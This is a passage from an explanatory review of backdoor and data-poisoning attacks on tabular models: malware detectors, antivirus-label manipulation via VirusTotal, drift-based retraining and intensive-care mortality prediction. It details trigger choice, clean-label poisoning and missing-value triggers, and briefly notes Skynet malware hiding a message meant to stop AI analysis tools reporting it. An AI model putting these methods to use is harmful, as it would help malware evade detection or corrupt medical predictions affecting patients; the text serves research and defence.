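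Putting the trigger in malware-like files removed much of that penalty. The greedy trigger's success rate rose to 87% on the 2018 data, and Isolation Forest still found none of the poisoned files. On the 2024 data, CorrCountAbsSHAP matched MinPopulation's 99% success rate but exposed only a tenth of the poison, while MinPopulation exposed all of it. In most rows, the choice of files barely changed the share of poison detected, so the attack became stronger without becoming much easier to detect.

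Two other defences gave similar rankings. HDBSCAN, which groups similar rows into clusters, found 64% to 77% of the malware-like files poisoned with MinPopulation or CountAbsSHAP values, and 27% to 44% of those poisoned with CorrCountAbsSHAP or Quantile95 values. Spectral Signatures, which looks for a direction in the data that poisoned rows share, found 59% to 98% of the first group and 1% to 10% of the second.

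Utomo and colleagues recommend CorrCountAbsSHAP and Quantile95 as the best compromises for an attacker. The evidence for preferring them to the older greedy method is mixed. On the 2018 data with malware-like files, the greedy trigger was stronger and better hidden than CorrCountAbsSHAP, but CorrCountAbsSHAP's success rate varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 19 points) that the difference in strength may not be real. On the 2024 data, CorrCountAbsSHAP was clearly stronger. The success rates were also measured on models trained with all the poison still in place, so a trigger with 99% success and 100% recall might achieve nothing against a company that cleaned its data first.

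### Why malware-like records teach the trigger better

The jump from 16% to 99% came from changing which harmless files carried the trigger. A model learns mainly from its mistakes, and it makes few mistakes on ordinary harmless files. Most of the classifiers in these experiments train on a loss whose slope, for one row, is

p − y,

where p is the model's predicted probability that the program is malicious, and y is 1 for a malicious program and 0 for a harmless one. A neural network adjusts its weights in proportion to this number, and gradient boosting fits each new tree to it.

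Suppose the model gives an ordinary harmless file a 1% chance of being malicious. In training, that file pulls the model towards "harmless" with a strength of 0.01. A harmless file that the model rates 90% likely to be malicious pulls with a strength of 0.9, as much as 90 ordinary ones. These suspicious-looking files all share the trigger but differ in their other features, so the model mostly learns to associate the trigger with harmless files.

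Utomo and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that malware-like files lie closer to the decision boundary. They don't explain why random files did so much worse on the 2024 data than on the 2018 data. The reason may be that the model was more accurate on the newer data (about 98.6% against 97.7%), so fewer random files were hard for it to classify.

The effect also appears in image classifiers. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Wicked Oddities*, studied an attacker who supplies the pictures for one class and can't see the other classes. The attacker runs the pictures through a publicly available network, which turns each one into a list of numbers, and poisons the pictures whose lists are furthest from their nearest neighbours in the class. When the trigger from *BadNets* was added to 5% of one class of CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 31% of the time with randomly chosen pictures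 and 86% to 90% of the time with pictures chosen this way, depending on the network.

### How attackers find such records

Severi's group and the *Jigsaw Puzzle* attack both poisoned random harmless files. *Being Single Has Benefits. Instance Poisoning to Deceive Malware Classifiers* (Shapira, Rosenberg and Shabtai, 2020) describes an early alternative for protecting particular malicious programs. The attacker puts the trigger in the harmless files closest to the malware by straight-line distance. On EMBER, this reduced detection of malware carrying the trigger from 99.23% to as little as 0%, depending on the amount of poison.

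Tian and colleagues instead look for harmless files that are unlike the rest of their class. They train a classifier and measure how far its output for each file is from the "harmless" label. A file's p-value is the share of all harmless files whose outputs are at least as far from that label, so a file with a p-value of 0.01 is less typical than 99% of its class. A classifier may memorise the labels of its training files, so each file must be scored by a model that wasn't trained on it. For EMBER, Tian's group split the harmless files into 100 parts and scored each part with a model trained on the others. They then poisoned only files with p-values below 0.01.

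They used the same triggers to compare the two ways of choosing records. The table shows what share of malware with eight-feature triggers a neural network trained on EMBER still recognised. "Nearest" means the harmless files closest to the target malware, and "atypical" means harmless files with low p-values.

| Trigger | No poisoning | 30 nearest | 30 atypical | 300 nearest | 300 atypical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
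| Greedy | 25.8% | 51.0% | 33.9% | 47.1% | 14.1% |
| LargeAbsSHAP with CountAbsSHAP | 100% | 54.6% | 7.0% | 12.2% | 1.5% |
| LargeAbsSHAP with MinPopulation | 100% | 49.3% | 5.4% | 14.7% | 1.5% |
| Lowest variation ratio | 100% | 0.04% | 0.02% | 1.3% | 0.03% |

Choosing atypical files helped every trigger. It helped the two LargeAbsSHAP triggers most and the lowest-variation trigger hardly at all, because that trigger lies in a region with so little data that almost any file works as a carrier. With 30 poisoned files, the greedy trigger hid less malware than it did with no poisoning, whichever files carried it.

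A harmless file can lie close to a malicious one while the classifier remains quite confident that it is harmless, because straight-line distance counts every feature, including the many that the classifier barely uses. With only two classes, the less confident the classifier is that a file is harmless, the higher the probability it assigns to the file being malicious. Harmless files with low confidence therefore resemble malware in the features the model relies on, which produces a large p − y. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to Shapira's method, which is designed to protect specific programs, whereas Tian's group tested the triggers on malware in general.

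Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Benignware Are Alike*, developed the malware-similar selection that Utomo's group borrowed. The method can compare files by their features, by the distributions of those features, or by how much each feature contributes to the prediction. Utomo's group compared the distributions.

The advantage of atypical records depends on the victim's model. When Tian and colleagues transferred attacks from a neural network to other classifiers, atypical files remained the better choice against LightGBM but had no clear advantage over the nearest files against a support vector machine trained on Android apps. A support vector machine depends only on the training rows near its boundary, so a few well-placed rows are enough to shift that boundary.

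Poisoning badly chosen records can weaken an attack. Tian's group planted 16-feature triggers in between one and 10,000 files, starting with the least typical and gradually adding more typical ones. Adding more typical files tended to weaken the backdoor, presumably because the network could classify them without the trigger and so gave it less weight. A single atypical file could reduce a network's accuracy on triggered EMBER malware to 0%.

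A poisoning rate is therefore of little use for judging an attack unless one also knows which records carried the trigger. In Severi's experiments, a neural network still detected 37% of malware carrying a 16-feature LargeAbsSHAP trigger after the attacker poisoned 6,000 random files. When Tian's group rebuilt both versions of this trigger and put them in 300 atypical files, their network detected about 1%.

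### Making harmless files look malicious

An attacker who can't find enough malware-like files can make some. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) describes an early version of this idea. The attacker reverses programs that researchers built to disguise malware, so that they make harmless files look malicious. Some of the reversed programs fooled a detector 97% of the time. The attacker adds the files to the training data to lower detection in general, without a trigger. Harmless files from a single program did about as much damage as disguised malware. When the attacker combined files from several programs, the harmless files did more damage than the disguised malware.

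*RAMP* (Xin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to backdoors. It targets two neural networks, MalConv and the newer MalConvGCG, that read a program's raw bytes instead of a table of features. The victim already has a trained detector and updates it with newly collected files. The attacker adds up to 20,000 bytes to each harmless file, either in unused gaps or in a new space made by shifting the program's first section. These bytes don't affect how the program runs. A genetic algorithm starts with random bytes and adjusts them to make the detector's score as malicious as possible. It tries 20 candidates in each of 50 rounds, or about 1,000 queries per file. The attacker then writes the trigger into a separate part of each file and submits the files with the most malicious scores.

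At a 1% poisoning rate, the trigger alone succeeded against MalConv 5% of the time. Adding the bytes raised this to 73% when they went into gaps and 65% when they went into the new space. At a 10% rate, the trigger alone succeeded 31% of the time, while success with the added bytes stayed at 73% for gaps and rose to 77% for the new space. The attacks with added bytes probably gained less because the first 1% already included the most malicious-looking files. Results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of about 20 percentage points at the 1% rate.

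MalConvGCG was harder to poison. At a 1% poisoning rate, the success rate rose from 10% to 14%, which is well within the variation between runs. At 10%, it rose from 27% to 46% with one placement and 38% with the other. A better trigger, optimised by another group, succeeded 65% of the time at the 1% rate, and more than 99% of the time when the attacker also disguised the files.

Files that look malicious to one detector may also look malicious to the antivirus engines that assign the labels, which would make a clean-label attack fail. To check this, Xin and colleagues submitted 100 poisoned files of each kind to VirusTotal, a service that runs many engines. The files averaged about 0.5 detections each, and only one in each hundred reached the five detections that EMBER2024 requires for a "malicious" label. Their bytes evidently exploited quirks of one neural network without making the files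 look suspicious to other software. When the genetic algorithm started from pieces of real malware instead of random bytes, however, 97 of 100 files reached the five-detection threshold.

Adding unoptimised random bytes brought no clear improvement over the trigger alone, so the added bulk doesn't explain the result. Bytes derived from malware did worst of all, even though they raised the detector's score just as much. Xin's group suggest that these files shared recognisable pieces of malware, which the network could associate with "harmless" instead of the trigger.

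The comparison with trigger-only files does not show whether making such files is better than finding them. *RAMP* also depends on programs having space for thousands of values that don't affect what the program does, and most tables have no such space. An attacker could make a borrower who repaid look riskier by changing other columns in the row, but each change would be a false statement about the borrower that someone might check.

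### The cost of keeping labels correct

Changing labels lets an attacker create the strongest possible conflict between a row's features and its label. A malicious program relabelled as harmless may have a p close to 1, so it shifts the model about as much as a single row can. Nguyen and colleagues explain that dirty-label attacks usually have an advantage because the attacker takes rows from other classes, whose features don't fit the new label, so the model has to rely on the trigger.

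Pleiter and colleagues measured the difference on ordinary tables, without specially selecting rows. On the Forest Cover Type data, attacking TabNet took 121 poisoned rows when the attacker had to keep the labels correct, roughly three times the 37 needed when the attacker could change them. The poisoning rates, 2% and 0.01%, greatly exaggerate this gap because the first is a share of the target class, which has only 6,075 rows, and the second is a share of the whole training set.

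The same point applies to their results on the loan and particle data, where clean-label attacks needed about twice the poisoning rate. If that rate is again a share of the target class, and the class makes up about half the table, twice the rate means about the same number of poisoned rows. Keeping the labels correct may therefore have required almost no extra rows on those two datasets.

The clean-label attack did much worse in some other cases. It did not reach a satisfactory success rate against SAINT on the two datasets with more than two classes, and XGBoost learned the backdoor only slowly on the forest data. A small target class also limits how many rows the attacker can poison. The malware experiments suggest that poisoning atypical rows would make the clean-label attack more effective, but Pleiter's group did not try this.

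## Can a malware author do this with real files, labels and threat feeds?

Malware authors can plant a backdoor using working files, but the attack is much weaker than when they can set the feature values in the table to anything they like. They also need a security company to collect the files and give them the labels the attack requires, a step researchers have mostly assumed rather than tested. People have fed doctored files to antivirus companies, whose products then flagged harmless programs, but the public accounts do not show that those files corrupted a machine-learning model.

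### From a vector to a working file

A malware detector receives a vector x = φ(z), where z is the file and φ is the code that extracts its features. An attacker in the feature space can edit x directly, but an attacker in the problem space has to find a working file z′ for which φ(z′) contains the trigger, and many vectors don't correspond to any working file. The attacker must also preserve what the file does, because a harmless program that becomes harmful may get the wrong label, and malware that stops working is not worth hiding.

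Severi and colleagues built a tool that writes a chosen trigger into Windows programs, but it could control only 17 of EMBER's 2,351 features. Most of the others are hashed, and an attacker can't easily work backwards from a hashed value to a change in the file. Removing these left 35. To avoid contradictory triggers, the researchers then removed every feature that more than one other feature affects, such as the total number of sections. The remaining 17 include version numbers, a timestamp, the file's size and counts of items such as web addresses.

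Some of the 17 features, such as file size, can only be increased, so a trigger that sets the size to 1.2 million bytes won't work on any program that is already larger. The attacker can either weaken the trigger so that it fits more files or discard the files it doesn't fit. Severi's group discarded them because Windows programs are plentiful.

One general-purpose tool could set 17 features of other people's programs. Attackers who write their own software could design it around the trigger from the start, so a skilled attacker could do more than the results below show.

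### What the limits cost

The table shows the share of triggered malware that the victim classifier still detected after the attacker poisoned 1% of the EMBER training set. It compares triggers made from 16 freely chosen features with triggers made from the 17 usable features.

| Victim | How the attacker built the trigger | 16 features, free choice | 17 usable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | LargeAbsSHAP with CountAbsSHAP | 0.02% | 55.8% |
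| LightGBM | LargeAbsSHAP with MinPopulation | 0.17% | 59.4% |
| LightGBM | Greedy | 0.06% | 83.2% |
| Neural network | LargeAbsSHAP with MinPopulation | 33.5% | 41.0% |
| Neural network | Greedy | 11.1% | 84.6% |

The greedy trigger lost the most strength, probably because the 17 usable features do too little to make a program look harmless. It is also the best hidden of the three triggers, so an attacker working with real files has to give up either most of the attack's strength or much of its concealment.

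Severi and colleagues describe the overall loss as slight and report that the restricted attack on LightGBM with 2% poison did about as well as the unrestricted attack with 1%. The right-hand column, from their tests of defences, suggests a larger loss, so results may vary considerably between runs.

Denying the attacker access to the victim's model made less difference than restricting the features. When the attacker chose the trigger using a surrogate model, LightGBM recognised 54.5% of triggered malware and the neural network 56.8%. Another attacker could only send files to LightGBM and read its outputs, which is enough to estimate SHAP values but takes a great deal of computing time. With 1% poison, this attack reduced LightGBM's detection rate to 44.6%. Severi's group call it slightly weaker than an attack with full access, although their table shows a higher detection rate, 55.8%, under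 the full-access attack.

The most restricted attacker had a surrogate model, a fifth of the training data and the 17 features, and used the greedy method. The attack lowered LightGBM's accuracy on triggered malware by about 11 percentage points with 1% poison and by about 40 points with 4% (24,000 files).

Severi and colleagues tried to add each of two triggers to 100 harmless and 100 malicious programs. To check whether the altered files still worked, they ran them in a sandbox, an isolated environment that records what a program does. Every harmless program that could take a trigger kept its harmless label. Of the malicious programs that could take one, 61% to 66% still behaved maliciously. Some files were unsuitable, mostly because they were too large. Of all the programs tested, the attacker could use up to 75% of the harmless ones and 47% of the malicious ones. The sandbox also failed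 to detect 7 of the 100 unaltered malicious programs, so some of the malware that seemed broken may still have worked.

These losses would not stop a patient attacker, who needs only a small share of the available harmless programs and can test each piece of malware before releasing it. The weaker effect on the detector is a bigger problem for the attacker, because the detector would still catch about half of the malware that carries the trigger.

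### Android apps and PDFs

For Android, Severi's group let the attacker add features but not remove them, because removing one might break the app. They also restricted the trigger to permissions and hardware components, which an app declares in a single file. The attacker narrowed Drebin's 545,000 features to 991, trained a LightGBM surrogate on them and used it to choose a 30-feature trigger. The victim was a linear support vector machine trained on all the features. With 2% poison, it recognised 42.9% of malware carrying the trigger, and its accuracy on clean apps fell by no more than 0.03 percentage points. *Jigsaw Puzzle* can use more features because it inserts working code taken from harmless apps.

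The attack on PDFs worked better. At a poisoning rate of 1.5%, a random forest recognised 21.09% of malicious PDFs carrying a 30-feature trigger. At lower rates, the results varied widely from run to run. The researchers edited the PDFs with an existing tool. Because of its bugs, they could use only 30 of the 35 features it was supposed to change, and only the files it altered correctly.

These results do not show that PDF detectors are easier to poison. The PDF detector used only 135 features, so the trigger set 22% of them, while the Windows trigger set less than 1% of its detector's features. The Android and PDF attacks also both used the greedy method. When Tian and colleagues tested greedy triggers on clean neural networks, they found that much of the effect was evasion, which requires no poisoning. Severi and colleagues do not report how their Android and PDF triggers affect a clean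 model, so it is unknown how much of the effect comes from poisoning.

### Where the labels come from

A security company needs tens or hundreds of millions of labelled files to train a good detector, according to Severi and colleagues. Harmless software is especially hard to cover because it includes custom programs, many versions of popular programs and the output of many different compilers. Companies therefore buy files from threat feeds, which are shared streams of user-submitted files. The best-known source is VirusTotal, where anyone can upload a file and more than 70 antivirus engines scan it. Subscribers can download the files along with the engines' verdicts.

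Dataset builders then turn the verdicts into labels with a simple rule. The first release of EMBER counted a file as malicious if at least 40 engines flagged it, while EMBER2024 requires only five.

Under this arrangement, attackers control the files but not the labels, so malware researchers concentrate on clean-label attacks. Such an attack works only if the trigger itself doesn't cause the engines to flag the file. Severi's group scanned their altered harmless programs with two commercial engines, and neither engine's result changed for any of them.

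The attacker must also upload enough files. Poisoning 1% of the training set takes 6,000 files for EMBER but 100,000 for a company that trains on ten million, and the company would have to select those files from the feed. In all of these experiments, the researchers added the poisoned files to the training sets themselves. They did not test whether a company would train on poisoned files submitted to a feed.

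### Making the engines mislabel files

Attackers who have no access to the labels can still influence them by fooling the antivirus engines. In *Trust Under Siege*, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) added a small piece of known malware, in a form that never runs, to harmless Android apps. About 20 engines on average then flagged the apps as malicious, which is enough for many datasets to label them as malware. Three widely used feature extractors ignore the part of the app that held the added piece, so a detector that relied on them would receive the vector of an ordinary harmless app with the label "malicious".

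Using about 40,000 apps, Lan and colleagues found that poisoning 1% of the training data worsened detectors' performance by 15% when the detectors had to keep false positives low. They could also make a detector flag a particular harmless app by poisoning 0.015% of the training data with altered copies of that app. Five copies were enough in some configurations. These attacks could damage a competitor's app or make a detector unusable, but they don't help malware evade detection.

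Yang, Wang and colleagues tried to change labels in both directions on Windows in *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (September 2026). Their attack exploits a difference between antivirus engines and the models that learn from them. Engines often look for short, specific patterns, so a tiny change can reverse a verdict. A learned detector summarises much more of the file, and the same change has little effect on that summary. Training then teaches the detector the wrong label for a file almost identical to the original.

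They tested 13 engines separately. Changing a few bytes made malware look harmless to an engine 91% of the time on average. They could also make harmless programs look malicious to ten of the engines, with an average success rate of 86%, but found no effective method for the other three.

They then chose 30 malicious and 30 harmless programs as targets and added altered copies of each, with the wrong labels, to the training data of eight detectors. The detectors used different inputs, including tables of features, raw bytes and images made from the files. An attack succeeded if a detector misclassified the unaltered program, so the attack is targeted and needs no trigger. The last two columns show the average success rate when the labels came from Microsoft Defender alone and when they came from all 13 engines.

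| Altered copies per target | Poisoning rate for all 60 targets | Labels from Defender | Labels from 13 engines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.22% | 64.6% | 56.3% |
| 10 | 0.40% | 79.8% | 70.4% |
| 25 | 0.96% | 90.6% | 82.1% |
| 50 | 1.87% | 94.8% | 83.3% |
| 100 | 3.71% | 97.9% | 92.1% |

The paper's main result is a 92.08% success rate with 0.06% poison per target. The 60 targets together required 3.7%, but the smaller figure still seems fair for an attacker with only one target. In separate tests with a single program, 100 copies were enough to make all eight detectors misclassify it. Accuracy on other files hardly changed.

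In the 13-engine experiment, a file was labelled harmless only if every engine agreed, which made malware hard to disguise. But the researchers ran the engines on their own computer and could scan files as often as they liked. Yang, Wang and colleagues also submitted 30 altered harmless programs and 30 altered malware files to VirusTotal, with less success. The number of engines flagging the harmless programs rose from 0 to an average of 25.9, far above the five that EMBER2024 requires for a malicious label but below the 40 that the first EMBER required. For the malware, the average fell from 52.4 to 29.4, which is still enough for a malicious label under EMBER2024's rule, so this part of the attack failed on the real service.

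On VirusTotal, the attack has therefore worked only in the direction that gets harmless software blocked. A malware author who wants a detector to miss a particular program must still make dozens more engines change their verdicts. Yang, Wang and colleagues estimate that this would require only small additional changes to the file, but they have not shown that it works. The attack also requires many near-identical copies of one program, which a company could find by comparing files before training.

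### Retraining on files that look new

Software changes, so companies have to keep retraining their detectors, and each round gives an attacker another chance to add files. Analysts can label only some of the new files by hand, so one proposal is to use a second model, called a drift detector, to pick the files that look least like the existing training data. Analysts label these files, and the company adds them to the training set.

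*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, August 2026) tested a clean-label backdoor against this arrangement. The attacker has two conflicting aims. The poisoned harmless files have to look new, or the company won't add them to the training set, but the malware that later carries the same trigger has to look familiar, or an analyst will examine and block it. In most tests, the analyst could check 500 files a month, out of 6,212 Windows programs or 4,103 Android apps.

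The attacker knew a tenth of the victim's original training data and could only increase feature values. On Windows, the attacker could increase only the 17 features from Severi's tool, out of 2,381 in this case. On Android, the attacker could in principle switch on any of 16,978 flags. This is a generous assumption because the researchers did not check whether a working app could have them.

They tested the same triggers on clean and poisoned classifiers, so the effect of poisoning can be separated from that of evasion. The table shows how much of the malware carrying the trigger a neural network misclassified as harmless, ignoring the drift detector. The Windows limits are on a scale where each feature ranges from 0 to 1 in the training data.

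| Limit on the trigger | No poisoning | With poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Windows, changes of up to 0.25 | 77.7% | 85.5% |
| Windows, changes of up to 0.5 | 97.6% | 99.9% |
| Windows, changes of up to 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Android, 50 flags | 72.1% | 87.8% |
| Android, 200 flags | 98.3% | 99.9% |

The attacker added 1,000 poisoned files on Windows and 4,000 on Android. Poisoning helped most with small triggers, where it added only 8 points on Windows and 16 on Android. Larger triggers worked almost as well without it, because the attacker had designed them to make malware look harmless to a clean model. A malware author who can change these features that much could skip the poisoning. The largest Windows changes are also unrealistic, because they let a feature rise to the highest value in the training data.

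When the drift detector used an autoencoder, adding more poison could make the attack less successful. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses each file's features into a short list of numbers and then tries to reconstruct the features from that list. The detector treats files with similar lists as similar. Yang, Lie and Papernot suggest that the autoencoder's capacity is too limited. To reconstruct many poisoned files accurately, it has to give them different lists, and this places files with the trigger further from ordinary harmless ones. Malware with the trigger then also looks new to the detector, so the analyst examines it.

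Their measurements support this explanation only in part. In one Windows test with a small autoencoder, the average distance between triggered malware and the centre of the harmless class rose from 1.15 to 2.33 as the attacker went from 100 to 1,000 poisoned files. With a larger autoencoder, it fell slightly, from 0.63 to 0.59. When the attacker designed the trigger on an ordinary neural network instead of an autoencoder, the distance changed little in either case.

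The experiment also assumed that every file the company added during retraining came from the attacker. In practice, the analyst would be choosing from a mix of poisoned files and genuine new software. The experiment did not measure how often the analyst would select the poisoned files, which is the main thing an attacker would need to know.

### Has it happened?

Someone sent doctored files to antivirus companies in the years up to 2013. Dennis Batchelder, Microsoft's antimalware research director, told Reuters in 2015 that many customers called one day in March 2013 because Microsoft's antivirus program had quarantined the code for a printer. He found that someone had put malicious code into a copy of the legitimate file. Microsoft had classified the copy as malicious, and its product then blocked the genuine file because the two looked so similar. Over the following months, his team found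 thousands of harmless files altered in this way. AVG's former chief technology officer described about four waves of such files a year for around four years, and Avast found doctored network drivers.

Who carried out the attacks is disputed. In the same Reuters report, published in August 2015, two anonymous former employees of the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky Lab said the company had made such files for more than ten years to harm its rivals. They said its engineers added malicious code to common programs and sent them anonymously to VirusTotal. Kaspersky Lab (2015) called the accusation "meritless and simply false" and said an unknown source had also targeted it in 2012. It also said leading antivirus companies met privately in October 2013 to discuss the attacks. Reuters had no evidence connecting Kaspersky with the printer incident. Named people at several companies confirm that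 the manipulation took place, but only the two anonymous sources attribute it to Kaspersky.

Kaspersky does acknowledge an experiment it made public in 2010. It had VirusTotal show that its own engine had flagged some harmless files, and within a week and a half as many as 14 other companies were flagging them too. (Reuters says there were 10 files, while Kaspersky Lab says it uploaded 20.) Boris Sharov, the head of its Russian competitor Dr.Web, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) about a similar test with two clean files that his company had slightly modified. Seven antivirus products flagged them at first, and half of all the products did a week later. When companies copy one another like this, their verdicts aren't independent, so requiring five or ten engines to agree offers less protection than it seems to.

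These incidents corrupted signatures and shared verdicts. A signature is a rule for flagging files that contain a certain pattern or closely resemble a known file. A company can fix a bad signature by deleting it, and Batchelder needed about six hours to trace the printer problem. A poisoned model is harder to repair because the error is spread across its parameters, so the company has to find the bad training files and train again. Models trained on verdicts from those years may have picked up some of the mistakes, but none of the executives reports this.

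The closest documented case is a 2020 incident that MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists as "VirusTotal Poisoning". Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Someone had used a code-rewriting program to make many variants of a single file and uploaded them to a virus-sharing platform within a short time. The variants shared between 74% and 98% of their code and all had the same compile time. Some would not run but still received the family's label.

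An early version of the entry, *added VirusTotal case-study*, stated that the variants poisoned the data that machine-learning models use to recognise the family. The description in the July 2026 version of the catalogue no longer says this. It does not name a model that trained on the files, report any change in a model's predictions, or give references, and it lists the culprit as unknown. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, has an entry with the same text, so it is not independent confirmation. The case is good evidence that someone flooded a feed with junk files that got a malware label, but weak evidence that a detector learned anything wrong from them.

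A more recent entry in MITRE ATLAS describes Skynet, malware with a hidden message meant to stop AI analysis tools from reporting it. This is attempted evasion, not poisoning, and it did not work on the language models that the security company Check Point tested.

Public reports are also more likely to reveal some kinds of poisoning than others. When an antivirus product blocks a printer, customers complain the same day. A successful backdoor would produce no complaints, because the product would miss the malware, as antivirus products sometimes do anyway. To recognise the cause, someone would have to notice that the missed files shared an unusual combination of features, and then find the same combination in harmless files from the training data.

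## How are models built on health records poisoned?

Researchers have planted backdoors in models that predict whether a patient will die, using two kinds of trigger. One makes small changes to the recorded measurements. The other changes which measurements are missing, and it needs much less poisoned data. In both attacks, the attacker changes the labels of the poisoned training records and must later alter the record of the patient whose prediction they want to control.

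### Predicting death in intensive care

Both experiments use the MIMIC-III benchmark of Harutyunyan and colleagues, in which a model uses data from the first 48 hours of intensive care to predict whether a patient will die in hospital. More than half of the values are missing.

Each hour has 17 variables, of which twelve are measurements: heart rate, breathing rate, temperature, oxygen saturation, the share of oxygen in the air the patient breathes, glucose, blood pH, height, weight, and systolic, diastolic and mean blood pressure. The other five are categories. One is capillary refill, which is how quickly colour returns to the skin after someone presses it. The other four are the Glasgow coma scale's scores for how well a patient opens their eyes, speaks and moves, and the total of those three scores.

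Some of these variables constrain one another. The total coma score must equal the sum of its three component scores, and mean blood pressure must lie between the diastolic and systolic values.

### Small changes to the measurements

In 2021, Joe, Mehra and colleagues designed a trigger that consists of small changes to the recorded values. They made these changes follow the correlations in real records so that the poisoned records would be statistically similar to genuine ones.

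For example, suppose two variables each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, as two blood pressure readings might. Raising both by 1 moves the record the same straight-line distance as raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1. But the Mahalanobis distance, which takes correlations into account, is about 1.0 for the first change and 4.5 for the second. A doctor would find the first change more believable, because the two pressures usually rise together.

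The attack succeeded 97% of the time on average with less than 5% of the records poisoned. It targeted a logistic regression, a simple neural network and an LSTM, which is a neural network that processes the hourly data in order. The attacker did not need to know which of the three models the hospital would use.

A trigger that follows the correlations is probably harder to learn, because it avoids the low-variance directions that Wang, Kundu and colleagues found work best. Missing values are another problem for the attacker, who can only change cells that contain a measurement. Each poisoned patient record therefore contains a different part of the pattern.

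### Missing values as a trigger

Joe, Park and colleagues (2022) used the pattern of missing values as the trigger in *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models*. The benchmark fills in every missing value before training, so a model given only the completed grid can't distinguish a new reading from an old one carried forward. Developers therefore often give the model the missingness mask too, which makes its predictions more accurate. The mask has 48 rows and 17 columns, or 816 cells, with a 1 for each measured value.

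To poison a record, the attacker does the following:

1. The attacker arranges the record into one row per hour, keeping the latest value if an hour has several.
2. The attacker fills the gaps by the benchmark's usual rule, which produces the record's own mask.
3. The attacker replaces this mask with the trigger mask. Where the trigger has a 0, the attacker deletes any measured value. Where it has a 1 and the record has a gap, the attacker writes in the value that the filling rule would have supplied, as if someone had measured it.
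4. The attacker converts the grid back into a raw record with its original times and reverses the label.

An invented example shows the effect on four hours of heart rates:

| Hour | Original record | Original mask | Trigger mask | Poisoned record | Value the model receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88 | 1 | 1 | 88 | 88 |
| 1 | missing | 0 | 1 | 88 | 88 |
| 2 | 121 | 1 | 0 | missing | 88 |
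| 3 | missing | 0 | 0 | missing | 88 |

The model would have received 88, 88, 121 and 121 from the original record, so the trigger also erased the rise in the patient's heart rate, although the attacker never chose a false number. Erasing such signs could change even a clean model's prediction.

Genuine masks have a recognisable structure, with some variables measured much more often than others. A mask filled at random lacks this pattern, even if it keeps the usual 57% of cells empty. Joe and colleagues therefore generated the trigger mask with a variational autoencoder, a kind of autoencoder whose training also makes the compressed lists of numbers follow a normal distribution. Ten passes through a set of genuine masks were enough to train it. The attacker can then draw a new list at random from the normal distribution and have the network turn it into a mask that no patient had but that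 resembles real ones.

### How well the missingness attack works

On a linear model, the new attack reached a 98% success rate with 0.4% of the training set poisoned, while the 2021 attack needed 3%. The mortality task has 21,139 stays, so 0.4% of its training set is fewer than 85 patients. The new attack also needed less poisoned data on the other three models, a simple neural network and two that process the hourly data in order.

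Joe and colleagues attribute the difference to the trigger's consistency. Every poisoned record has the same complete mask, whereas the earlier trigger varied between patients. The number of cells probably helps too. A linear model can give hundreds of cells small weights that add up to a large effect only when a record matches the trigger closely, even though it can't learn a rule that requires all of the cells at once.

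Joe and colleagues tested the attack in two directions. In the false-alarm version, the attacker puts the trigger in the records of survivors and labels them as deaths. In the missed-death version, the attacker relabels patients who died as survivors. For each version, they measured the area under the precision-recall curve on a mix of test patients who carried the trigger and ordinary patients of the other class. With 2% poison, this area fell by as much as 0.45, and raising the rate to 5% made little further difference.

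The poisoned models did worse than guessing, which would give an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.115 because 11.5% of the test patients died. A model can score lower than that if it tends to rate survivors as more likely to die than the patients who died. If it ranked every survivor above every patient who died, the area would be about 0.06.

The fall of 0.45 appears to come from poisoning rather than evasion, because the procedure applies the trigger to the test patients even when the training data are clean. The 98% success rate has no such comparison, so some of those successes may come from the deleted measurements.

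On ordinary test patients, the area fell by only about 0.01 on average, but the missed-death attack visibly weakened the models at a 5% poisoning rate. Deaths make up 13.5% of the training set, so an attacker who relabels 5% of the set as survivors removes more than a third of the deaths.

The attack can also target a group of patients. Joe and colleagues chose patients who weighed more than 80 kg. When they poisoned only these patients' records, the trigger also worked on lighter patients. They therefore added the trigger to some lighter patients' records (2.5% of the data) and left those labels correct. This taught the models to ignore the trigger in lighter patients, much as *Jigsaw Puzzle* protects only one malware family. The backdoor became more selective, but in the missed-death version two of the four models no longer did worse than guessing on the heavier patients.

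A test of whether the trigger looked ordinary compared 100 generated masks with 100 genuine ones. In 45% of the pairs, the two masks were more alike than the median pair of genuine masks, where a perfect imitation would score 50%. An inspector who looked at one poisoned record would probably notice nothing. But the attacker puts the same mask into every poisoned record, and the masks of two real patients are very unlikely to match in all 816 cells. The comparison did not test whether an inspector would notice the repeated masks.

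The attack also depends on whether the developer gives the model the mask. Without it, the model can learn the pattern only indirectly, through the filled-in values, and Joe and colleagues expect the attack to be weaker.

### Hiding values without changing labels

An attack on hospital records would be easier to conceal if it left the labels alone. Changing a label from "died" to "survived" is easy in a research file, but in a hospital the false label would contradict the discharge record and probably the bill.

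Koyuncu, Gittens and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting the Data Gap*, describe an attacker who can only hide values. The attacker tries to make the analyst conclude that an important variable has no effect, rather than planting a backdoor. Suppose three survivors have glucose levels of 5, 6 and 7, and three patients who died have levels of 9, 10 and 11. The two groups' averages differ by 4. If the attacker hides the 10 and the 11, and the analyst fills both gaps with the average of the four remaining values, 6.75, the difference shrinks to 1.5.

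The attacker has an enormous number of ways to choose which values to hide. Koyuncu and colleagues train a small neural network to give each value a probability of being hidden, which avoids searching the choices one by one. These probabilities can change smoothly, so the attacker can use gradients to solve the two-level problem.

In an artificial example with two variables, hiding one variable in 8.4% of the rows made that variable look irrelevant. Its p-value was 0.688, and analysts usually regard an effect as real only if the p-value is below 0.05. The model's accuracy fell only from 83.6% to 83.1%, so checking accuracy would not have revealed the attack.

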